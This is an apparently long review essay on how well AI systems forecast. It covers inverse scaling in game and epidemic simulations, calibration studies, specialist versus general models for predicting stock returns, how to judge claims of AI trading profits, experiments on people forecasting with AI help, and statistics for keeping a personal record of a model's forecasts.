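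Supplying the facts in the prompt did not guarantee good forecasts. In the epidemic simulator, the models received the disease's characteristics and the number of cases so far. More capable models forecast better here (correlation 0.75, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.88), whereas they forecast worse on the unlabeled epidemics. But only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast made by putting the supplied figures into the standard epidemic equations.

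In another Freeciv experiment, each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. On average, the fact did not improve the forecasts. When a fact should have changed the probability noticeably, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Forecasts changed by an average of 17 percentage points, while the true probability changed by an average of 7.

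### Newer models on the same game

The Freeciv results also differed between May and November. In May, more capable models did better on yes/no questions but worse on range questions at long horizons. In November, they did better on range questions, with a correlation of 0.59 that was positive at every horizon. On yes/no questions of middling probability, the correlation was only 0.18.

The November paper neither cites the May one nor explains the change. The newer models may have stopped making runaway forecasts. The tests also differ in several ways. The November test looked at most 150 turns ahead, compared with 210 in May, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns. More of the November range questions may also concern quantities that can only increase, such as technologies and completed wonders. In May, more capable models had done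 slightly better on technologies.

The newer models were still poor at these questions. The best had an average error of 0.40 on the study's scale, compared with 0.07 for a simple rule that added the average change seen in other games to the current value. The rule had an unfair advantage because most quantities grew strongly after turn 60, and it included the base rate for that growth. The models saw only one game's report and could not work out the base rate from general knowledge of strategy games.

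People may find such questions just as hard. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten people answered 24 range questions about Freeciv. Their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

Inverse scaling is therefore an established risk for some models when they forecast accelerating series and the score reflects the size of their errors. The evidence does not support extending this finding to the newest models or to forecasting in general.

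### Reasoning and confidence

Longer reasoning may not stop runaway forecasts. Merrill and colleagues set reasoning to a minimum, or turned it off, in nearly all their tests on epidemics and real data, so the models may have performed at their worst in those tests. But when they reran three of the most capable models with extended reasoning on the eight named measles seasons, the scores at 16 and 20 weeks changed by about 4% at most. Reasoning helped somewhat more at 8 and 12 weeks. In the game worlds, 11 models used reasoning by default. The correlation among those models was −0.56, at least as negative as in the full group, but it was not significant with so few models.

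In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) concluded that more reasoning makes calibration worse. The study introduced KalshiBench, a set of Kalshi questions, and tested five models on 300 of them that closed after every model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, got 65% of the answers right but had a calibration error of 0.395. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% right with an error of 0.120. Claude was the only model to beat always forecasting the 40% base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240.

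The GPT-5.2 figure probably results from a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked each model to answer yes or no and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered yes on only 69 of the 300 questions but gave a confidence above 50% on 299. It seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. When the correct answer is no, a response of "no, 95%" is then read as 95% confidence in yes.

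If we read GPT-5.2's probabilities as confidence in its own answers, their average of 80% is about 15 percentage points above its accuracy. The model is still overconfident, but much less than the published figure suggests. Three of the other models show smaller signs of the same confusion. Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree, so part of its lead may come from following the instructions.

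Even without this problem, the comparison would be weak evidence about reasoning, because Nel compared different companies' models instead of one model at several reasoning settings. Metaculus did vary the setting, and found better results with more reasoning. Poor calibration on real events persists, however. In *FutureSim*, which replayed the news from January to March 2026, many leading AI agents were worse calibrated than a predictor that always gives the same forecast.

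## Do finance models gain from specialist knowledge?

Human analysts who cover fewer industries tend to forecast earnings better, but specialist knowledge rarely helps anyone forecast share prices. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* (2025), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, makes a stronger case for specialization in AI. It argues that a small model trained on the right data will forecast better than a large one trained on everything.

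Much of the argument comes from Alexander Denev, co-founder of Turnleaf Analytics, which forecasts inflation with machine learning. Denev and colleagues compared their own simple models with ChatGPT-style tools and with general forecasting models from Google and Amazon. Denev said the general models' errors were "very large", but the article gives no figures.

Denev's explanation is that big models learn from data going back as far as possible, including data that no longer matters, and need a lot of new data before they change. A small model has fewer parameters to adjust, so it can change faster. For example, when shares in gold companies jumped in January as investors sought protection against inflation, a small inflation model that used those shares as an input could respond quickly.

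Jeff Shen, an investment chief at the asset manager BlackRock, said the firm had tried forecasting with language models but now puts more effort into "online learning", in which a model is updated continuously. BlackRock already compares 300 market variables with their values in earlier periods and adjusts its models based on which periods the present resembles.

Both firms have a commercial interest in this argument. Turnleaf's forecasts compete with those of general models, and BlackRock manages money using its own methods. They may still be right, but outsiders cannot check Turnleaf's comparison without the numbers.

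The article also treats language models' inability to unlearn the past as a weakness. This makes backtests unreliable because of look-ahead contamination, but it doesn't make forecasts worse.

### Number series and events

Forecasting a number series, such as monthly inflation, means continuing it from its past values. Forecasting an event, such as a government imposing a tariff, usually means weighing written facts and reports. Slow retraining matters less for forecasting events, because a language model can use reports about a new tariff even if its training data didn't cover it.

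The Google and Amazon models in Denev's comparison were probably TimesFM and Chronos or their relatives. These time series foundation models learn from large collections of number series, much as language models learn from text. They store no facts about central banks or companies, so if they forecast inflation badly, too much factual knowledge can't be the reason. The reason may be that patterns from other series don't carry over to inflation.

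The article's academic evidence is a 2024 study by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Washington. They found that forecasting systems predicted a range of number series just as well when their language model was removed. Scrambling the order of the input numbers hurt these systems no more than other kinds, so the language model seemed to add no special understanding of sequences. The study is good evidence against using a language model to process raw numbers, but it has little bearing on the leading forecasting systems of 2026, which use language models to search for evidence and reason about it.

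### General and specialist models of stock returns

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025; updated November 2026) is a much larger study that tested whether training on many kinds of time series helps to predict share prices. It used each American share's past daily returns to forecast the next day's return, with about 18 million forecasts covering 2001 to 2023.

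The researchers tested Chronos and TimesFM as released, fine-tuned them by continuing their training on stock returns, and trained smaller versions from scratch on stock returns alone. They compared these models mainly with CatBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each year they retrained every model except the released ones, using only data from before the test year.

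They measured the size of the errors with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared returns)

Forecasting zero for every share scores exactly 0, and a negative R² is worse than that. They also simulated a portfolio that each day bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by how much returns vary:

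Sharpe ratio = √252 × average daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

The factor √252 converts daily figures to annual ones, assuming 252 trading days a year. The table shows results for models given 512 days of past returns, before trading costs and with equal amounts invested in each share.

| Model | Training | R² | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Stock returns only | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
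| Chronos, 710 million parameters | As released | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, 710 million | Fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, 46 million | Stock returns only | −0.59% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, 500 million | As released | −2.80% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, 500 million | Fine-tuned | −146.79% | −4.1% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, 20 million | Stock returns only | −14.75% | 30.1% | 3.61 |

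The small specialist versions earned far more than the large general ones, and CatBoost earned more still. The released models may even have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could include some of the test years. The fine-tuning results are less conclusive because the researchers used only the developers' recommended settings, and others might have worked better.

Even CatBoost had a slightly negative R². A portfolio can still profit from such forecasts if they rank the shares correctly, so discrimination matters more than the size of the errors. Toto, another general model, had an R² of −111% as released, but its Sharpe ratio was 6.10, nearly as good as CatBoost's. General training therefore doesn't always fail on stock returns, but an investor would have had to know in advance which model to pick.

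With only five days of past returns, the released Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99 because it consistently ranked shares in the wrong order. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it predicted recent movements would continue, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse. If so, its errors came from applying a pattern it had learned from other kinds of data.

### When broader training data helps

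Adding shares from other countries to CatBoost's training data lowered its Sharpe ratio on American shares from 6.39 to 4.67. Adding worldwide returns alone didn't help the small TimesFM either. But when the training data also included monthly series on companies' characteristics, such as profitability and debt, TimesFM's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's.

The researchers then replaced the company data with an equal amount of data from randomly generated curves. The Sharpe ratio was still 7.07. The curves contained no information about any company, so financial knowledge cannot explain this gain. Varied examples seem to have helped the model learn patterns in general, provided it also trained on stock returns.

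These results also help test Denev's claim that large models adapt slowly. Foundation models, CatBoost and much simpler methods all performed worse toward the end of the test period, so model size can't be the main reason for the decline. However, the specialist models were all retrained yearly, so the study can't show whether BlackRock's continuous updating would have done better.

None of these portfolios was a realistic investment. With 512 days of past returns, CatBoost earned 126% a year on the smallest quarter of companies but only 1.4% on the largest quarter, and shares in small companies cost more to trade. Trading costs of 0.2% of the portfolio a day add up to about 50% a year, which turns CatBoost's 47% gain into a small loss. At that cost, the TimesFM version with artificial data roughly broke even, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.06. At 0.4% a day, every model in the comparison lost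 money. The researchers charged these costs on every position every day, including shares the portfolio already held, so they probably overstated what a careful trader would pay.

### Small language models that read financial news

FinText applies the specialist approach to text. The University of Manchester announced it in *Time Machine for Business and Finance* (2024) as a set of 68 language models reaching back to 2007. Each model learned only from text available up to a particular year, which prevents look-ahead contamination. The models come in two sizes, with 125 million and 51 million parameters, according to Iván in *Re(Visiting) Large Language Models in Finance*, a newsletter from the investment firm Noax Capital.

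LeCompte's *Streamlined, Focused AI and Stock Return Prediction* summarizes the trading test by Eghbal Rahimikia and Felix Drinkall. Each morning, the models read Dow Jones news about individual companies and estimated the chance that each share would rise. A simulated portfolio then bought the 20% of shares with the highest estimated chances and bet against the 20% with the lowest. The researchers trained the system on news from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 2017 to 2023.

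The larger FinText model's portfolio earned 145% a year before trading costs when it invested the same amount in each share. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.45 before costs and 1.50 after. When the portfolio weighted shares by company size, it earned 37% a year before costs, and its Sharpe ratio after costs was −0.64. According to Iván's newsletter, FinText's advantage survives trading costs, but that is true only of the portfolio that invested as much in small companies as in large ones.

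In a talk abstract, Rahimikia (2024) reported that FinText beat Llama models about 50 times its size. This supports specialist training, especially since the Llama models could have had the advantage of learning about events in the test years. But FinText has only 125 million parameters, so the Llama models had about 6 billion, and the result doesn't show how FinText would compare with the leading models of 2026. FinText was also given news about the companies, so the test measured how well models interpret financial language more than how many financial facts they store.

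### Industry specialists run short of data

Specialist training can also be too narrow. Quantpedia's *Are Sector-Specific Machine Learning Models Better Than Generalists?* describes a study by Hanauer, Soebhag, Stam and Hoogteijling that compared three kinds of model for predicting monthly stock returns. The generalist learned from all American shares, while each specialist learned from one of 12 industries. The hybrid also learned from all shares, but the researchers first adjusted every figure relative to the company's industry. For example, a level of debt that is normal for an electricity company could look high for a software company.

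The data covered 1957 to 2023 and included 153 characteristics of each company. According to LeCompte's *Industry Expert Versus Generalist Financial AIs*, the researchers left out the smallest companies and weighted the portfolios by company size, so small companies probably affected these results less than they affected FinText's.

The hybrid had a higher Sharpe ratio and lower risk than either alternative. The specialists did worse because each had, on average, only a twelfth of the data, and complex models need many examples. The generalist predicted fairly well, but its portfolio tended to carry unintended bets on whole industries, which made its returns more volatile. In a thesis that Hanauer supervised, Witter (2025) similarly found that neural networks learned more from all sectors together than from one sector at a time.

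In this case the useful specialist knowledge was an adjustment for industry, and the model still needed broad data to learn from. But CatBoost did worse with worldwide data, which shows that broader data doesn't always help. For these methods at least, shares in other American industries seem to be more useful for predicting an American company's shares than shares in other countries are.

### Adding finance knowledge to a general model

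A developer can also leave a general model's parameters alone and supply specialist knowledge in the prompt. Hornuf, Streich and Töllich (2024), in *Domain-specific knowledge and LLM performance*, set out an experiment to test which kinds of knowledge help. Seven language models would divide an investor's money among a bond fund and 12 American shares. They would do this for 12 imaginary investors under each of five conditions:

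- no extra information
- a summary of textbook chapters on investment theory
- six figures for each share, such as its recent return and its price relative to earnings
- a summary of management's discussion in each company's annual report
- all of this information together

Under the plan, about 100 American financial advisers would also do the same task, without extra information and with bonuses for good results. The design separates knowledge of theory from facts about particular companies, whereas training on financial text mixes the two. It uses risk-adjusted returns, since a model could earn more simply by putting less money in bonds. It also measures performance before and after the recommendations. The later returns are the better test, because a model may have learned which shares had already done well.

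*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports a related comparison from a live test. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to rate the 35 shares in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each set of ratings, they simulated buying the five highest-rated shares and betting against the five lowest. The table shows the four chatbots' average results.

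| Instructions | Monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index |
|---|---|---|
| A simple request for ratings | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| A detailed method for rating shares | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| The same method, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

With the simple request, the chatbots' returns were indistinguishable from the index's, despite their broad knowledge and web access. Returns improved a lot with the detailed method, which specified 12 measures, how to weight them and a search for the latest data. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the financial method and how much from fresher information.

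The chatbots made basic mistakes with both facts and finance. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of Amadeus, the Spanish travel technology firm. Some treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although the method counted it as good value. In another case, a model calculated a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56.

Ten months are too few to establish that these systems beat the market. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the returns of all four chatbots statistically significant when human reviewers corrected the chatbots' errors. But with ten observations, the usual test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) of about 2.26. Gemini (3.12) and Perplexity (3.01) exceeded that threshold, but ChatGPT (2.02) and DeepSeek (1.68) did not. The reviewers could also keep making corrections after the first trading day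 of the month, when the simulated portfolio had already bought its shares. They used only earlier information, but they may have known how prices had moved since.

Official company filings helped most when the chatbots had little other guidance. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, adding filings raised the average monthly return from about −0.1% to 1.8% with the simple request, and from 1.9% to 2.7% with the detailed method. With human correction, the return was slightly lower with filings than without. DeepSeek did worse with filings, apparently because it often failed to read long documents in full.

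General models may be most useful in finance when they add to an established method. Anic (2025) had a language model read recent news and judge whether shares that had risen would keep rising. Choosing and weighting shares by the model's scores improved on a standard strategy of buying recent winners. The improvement continued after the model's training cutoff and remained after accounting for trading costs. Anic works at the investment firm Finreon, which has an interest in such strategies.

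### What trading profits can prove

Two startups that build forecasting systems around general language models claim large trading gains. In 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rose. Alexander believes both companies, but notes that the stock market result could be luck.

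A simple calculation shows how surprising the Kalshi result would be without skill. If every bet is fair, a trader's expected wealth stays at $35 however they bet. The chance of reaching $2 million therefore cannot exceed

35 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 57,000

Fees make the chance even smaller. So if the account started with $35 and the founder added no money later, luck is a poor explanation for success in a single attempt. But people hear about the winners, and if 10,000 unskilled traders each took this gamble using the best possible strategy, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 16%.

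The stock market claim needs a different check. For a steady strategy, the t-statistic is roughly

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

Suppose the portfolio beats its benchmark by 25% a year and this margin typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year. The ratio of the two is 1.25, so it would take more than two and a half years to reach a t-statistic of 2. If the margin varied by only 10 points, it would take about eight months. Selection again calls for a higher threshold, because the luckiest of 20 firms with no skill would typically have a t-statistic of almost 1.9.

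To rule out luck, a company would need to publish every bet with its time, price, size and fees, along with all deposits and the results of its other accounts and abandoned strategies. Better still, it could name one account in advance and let outsiders follow it. Many small, unrelated bets would be more convincing than a few large ones. Competition results can also change quickly. Preseen placed third in the spring Metaculus Cup, but one of its bots was 40th in the summer contest when Alexander wrote.

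Even a real profit may not come from better judgment. Alexander points out that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, which would take people far longer. A trader who acts on news before others can also profit without knowing anything unusual. To test for this, one could recalculate the profits as if each bet had been placed an hour later. If they disappeared, speed was probably the main advantage. The Preseen founder said that the system had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and that similar AIs were starting to compete for them.

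Alexander guesses that the best AI systems are slightly better than the best people in finance and slightly worse elsewhere. Preseen's bot, for example, beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament. Large hedge funds such as Bridgewater also try to hire human superforecasters, which suggests that general forecasting skill is valuable to investors.

### Do models and human analysts specialize for the same reasons?

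Models and people both forecast worse when they apply patterns that don't hold. The finance graduate students in Yates and colleagues' experiment seem to have relied on signs that did not predict share prices, and Chronos seems to have extrapolated short-term trends. In both cases, a forecaster that assumed fewer patterns would have done better. The same may be true of well-known market commentators. By November 19, 2026, LeCompte's site had graded 1,206 predictions by 42 of them since 2022. They were right 41% of the time, while always predicting that shares would rise would have been right 62% of the time.

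Market competition also limits both expert investors and models. In Ericsson and colleagues' review, expert investors beat stock indexes before trading costs but not after. Most of the models' simulated profits also disappeared after realistic costs or depended on small companies. Patterns that look profitable may last longest where trading costs are too high to exploit them.

But narrow specialization seems to work differently for models than for human analysts. An analyst has limited time, so covering fewer industries leaves more time to study each company, talk to its managers and follow its news. Hanauer and colleagues' industry models got no such benefit, because restricting a model to one industry removed training examples without adding information about the remaining companies. Unlike a person, a large model can learn about every industry without neglecting any of them.

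Company earnings, where human specialists have their clearest advantage, are also hard for machines to forecast. *Expectations Matter* found that 80% of the machine-learning earnings forecasts it tested failed to beat analysts. The most accurate one beat them consistently, mainly by correcting predictable biases in the analysts' earlier errors. Its success therefore depended on the analysts' forecasts as well as on knowing how they tend to go wrong.

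## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI forecast?

Tournament results show how well particular AI systems forecast on average over many questions, most of which resolved within months. These averages are only a rough guide to whether a user should trust a single forecast, because the user may be using a different model or asking a different kind of question.

### Why a convincing answer can mislead

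Accurate facts in a model's explanation don't show that its probability is a good one. Suppose a model gives a drug a 70% chance of approval and describes how the compound works, how earlier trials went and what regulators objected to last time. Even if the user checks these facts and finds no mistakes, the same facts could accompany an answer of 40%. They are evidence of good recall or good search, but the probability also depends on how the model weighed them.

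Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. For forecasts, this remedy depends on the internal confidence being well calibrated, which it often isn't.

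Showing people sources can also make them more confident in wrong judgments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims without help had little confidence in their judgments. Those who saw a model's explanation or retrieved passages had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Retrieved passages raised confidence more than explanations did, whether the judgments were right or wrong.

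*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions together with AI systems, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. But these studies all used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. People who use forecasts may wait months to find out whether their trust was justified, so they have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

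### What happens when people forecast with a model

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a large early experiment on forecasting with AI help. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six quantities for the end of the year, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that did not give forecasts.

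People who used the careful assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the biased one had an average error 28% lower. This is surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, when the researchers asked the assistants directly about migrants, the biased one's figure was 471% too high and the careful one's was 20% too high. So people probably did more than copy the assistants' forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder.

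In one question, many participants seem to have confused the computing power of the Bitcoin network with Bitcoin's price. The biased assistant happened to steer people away from that error by giving much higher numbers. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Better and worse forecasters gained about equally, although the researchers measured skill with only a short test. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how much people gained compared with forecasting alone.

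A newer pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), found that the benefit depended on how people used the model. Ming analyzed 77 people who worked in small teams but each gave their own forecasts. Each team answered ten of 30 Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming sorted the people with access to a model into three groups by how they used it. The table gives Brier scores.

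| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models working alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136 (lower is better), only slightly better than people without it. Even the weakest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 0.071 on its own. Most participants would have done better by copying their model's probabilities exactly. Those who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than someone who always answers 50%.

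Intelligence predicted accuracy among people working alone, but not among those with AI. Skill at seeing other people's perspectives still predicted accuracy among those with AI, with a correlation of −0.32 with the Brier score (lower scores are better). Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, but the people who would otherwise have copied the AI's answers did no better than people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

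These findings need a larger test. Ming assigned the working styles after the fact, so people who reasoned back and forth may already have been better forecasters. The people who "adopted" the model's answer scored worse than any of the four models, so they cannot have copied its answers consistently. Ming also excluded one participant with a recorded score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squared errors and suggests a fault in the data.

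### Keeping a record

Users can check a model on their own kind of question:

1. Before the outcome is known, record the exact question, the date, the version of the model and its probability.
2. Record a base rate from past cases. If a market price exists, record that too, as a harder comparison.
3. Once the question resolves, calculate the squared error of each forecast.
4. Subtract the model's squared error from the base rate's, and average these differences over all questions.

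A positive average means that the model beat the base rate, but luck can produce a small lead. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the average over n questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × s ÷ √n. An observed lead of d is larger than this margin when

n > (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

With s = 0.15 and d = 0.02, this gives (14.7)², or about 216 resolved questions. These values are realistic. In the earlier worked example, the forecaster who said 20% or 50% beat the 30% base rate by 0.02, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.13.

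Even 216 questions may not be enough to detect a true lead of 0.02, because the observed lead will be smaller than the true one about half the time. The table's last column shows how many questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of each size, again with s = 0.15.

| Lead over the base rate | Questions for an observed lead to exceed the margin | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead |
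|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 860 | about 1,770 |
| 0.02 | about 216 | about 440 |
| 0.05 | about 35 | about 71 |

A user who logs four questions a week needs about a year to reach 216 questions, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Related questions also provide less evidence, since one surprise could spoil twenty forecasts about the same election. A personal record is therefore most useful for detecting large faults, because a few dozen questions are usually enough to show that a model scores 0.05 worse than the base rate.

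The same record can correct overconfidence. One could replace each stated probability with the observed frequency, but this needs a lot of data. If 16 of 20 events given a 90% chance happened, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With few questions, it is safer to move every forecast toward its base rate by the same proportion:

adjusted probability = b + k(f − b)

Here b is the base rate and f is the model's probability. With outcomes o coded 0 or 1, the value of k that gives the best Brier score on the recorded questions is

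k = sum of (f − b)(o − b) ÷ sum of (f − b)²

If k is close to 1, the forecasts need little correction, and if it is close to 0, the user should rely on the base rate. In the worked example, the overconfident forecaster gave forecasts of 0% and 100% for events that happened 20% and 50% of the time, so k is about 0.3. The adjustment changes those forecasts to 21% and 51%, about one percentage point from the true frequencies. The user should then test the correction on new questions, since any formula looks better on the data used to fit it.

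### Questions that leave no useful record

Long-term questions resolve too late for this method. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources within five minutes, for $8. Even in 2040, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a better forecast than 15%. A user can still check the system's forecasts for contradictions, though consistent forecasts can be inaccurate. For example, the chance that the rate halves by 2035 cannot be higher than the chance that it halves by 2040.

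Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is putting money and energy into such a treaty, decided that this was probably not a kind of question these systems are good at, but admitted that rejecting the first unwelcome forecast was "a bad look". It would be more convincing to decide, before seeing a system's answers, which kinds of question to trust it on.

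Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even over short periods. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. An insurer would care a great deal about an estimate that was double the true risk, but the first forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is only (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. The differences between their scores vary less than in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of about 0.002, but it would still take about 1,500 independent cases to distinguish that advantage from chance.

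Judgments of quality may have no outcome to score, so researchers compare models with experts instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

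Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable. Still, broad knowledge and general ability did not guarantee good judgment on this task.

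Baig and colleagues found two likely causes. Reversing the order of the proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Users can check for this by asking twice, once in each order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Judging by its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same prompt.

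The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The same reader objected that the models used little reasoning and had no web search. Agreement with researchers also doesn't show which proposals would succeed.

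Other tests suggest that models approve too much. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models approved about 65% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. Stricter instructions helped them catch about 85% of these, but their overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must also have rejected many sound proposals.

The polish of models' own proposals can be misleading. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025. Experts compared proposals with papers published in 2026, without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

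### When several models agree

Agreement between models is less reassuring than it looks, because their developers train them on much of the same text and they may read the same news and market prices. Suppose n forecasts have equally large errors with an average squared size of v, and the correlation between any two errors is c. If the errors average out to zero over many questions, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is

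v × [c + (1 − c) ÷ n]

If the errors of ten forecasts are unrelated, averaging the forecasts reduces the squared error by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 18%, and even a thousand forecasts would reduce it by less than 20%. The 0.8 is an illustration, and the true correlation will differ between subjects. Small teams of good bots beat the best single bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, so their errors were not identical.

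Preseen's system gave the cold question an 8.8% chance, close to FutureSearch's 7%. Such systems usually rely on general models like ChatGPT or Claude, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. A human superforecaster gave Alexander an estimate of 5–10%, which is somewhat better evidence, although people and models may also share sources and assumptions.

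*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that high accuracy is not enough to guarantee that a person and a model will do better together than either does alone, because the result also depends on how their errors correlate. On several forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain, and prompts meant to make the models' errors offset people's errors had limited success.

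If many people consult the same model, their errors may also become more alike. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd's combined judgment worse. Schoenegger and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they left out the Bitcoin question. The biased assistant reduced people's average error, but their group's median forecast had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group. With all six questions included, the group using the biased assistant had the most accurate median forecast, so the experiment doesn't show consistent harm.

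### Should people delegate forecasting?

De Neufville thinks people can delegate much of the work of forecasting to AI. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up base rates and do detailed calculations for almost every part of a question. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results published in Amharic by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

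De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in this argument, acknowledges that its AI agents cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, can be overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Extra analysis may also have limited value. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Even if they are right, AI forecasts would still be useful if they were as good as those of trained people and far cheaper.

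Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is more concerned about what people lose by delegating forecasting to AI. Planning for possible futures brings experts and decision-makers together to think through a problem, and they learn from doing it, much as people learn from writing an essay but not from generating one. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. He also worries that powerful companies control the AI systems, since a forecast can influence the events it describes.

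These arguments apply to different uses. A shop forecasting tomorrow's demand for bread loses little by skipping the discussion. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts worked best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. A government considering sanctions, however, needs officials who understand why a forecast might fail. De Neufville agrees that decision-makers need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, but expects AI to make such explanations affordable for everyone.

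A more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a bakery study in which AI support improved forecasts of the next day's sales and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A baker who loses more from a missed sale than from an unsold loaf should bake more than the expected demand.

Even an accurate forecast can mislead someone making a choice. Alexander gives the example of a party choosing a presidential candidate. Suppose the party would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the government anyway. A model might correctly give the socialist a 90% chance of winning if nominated, compared with 50% for a moderate. But the moderate might still do better in any given economy. The party needs to know how changing the candidate would affect the result with everything else held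 fixed, and no election can test that directly.
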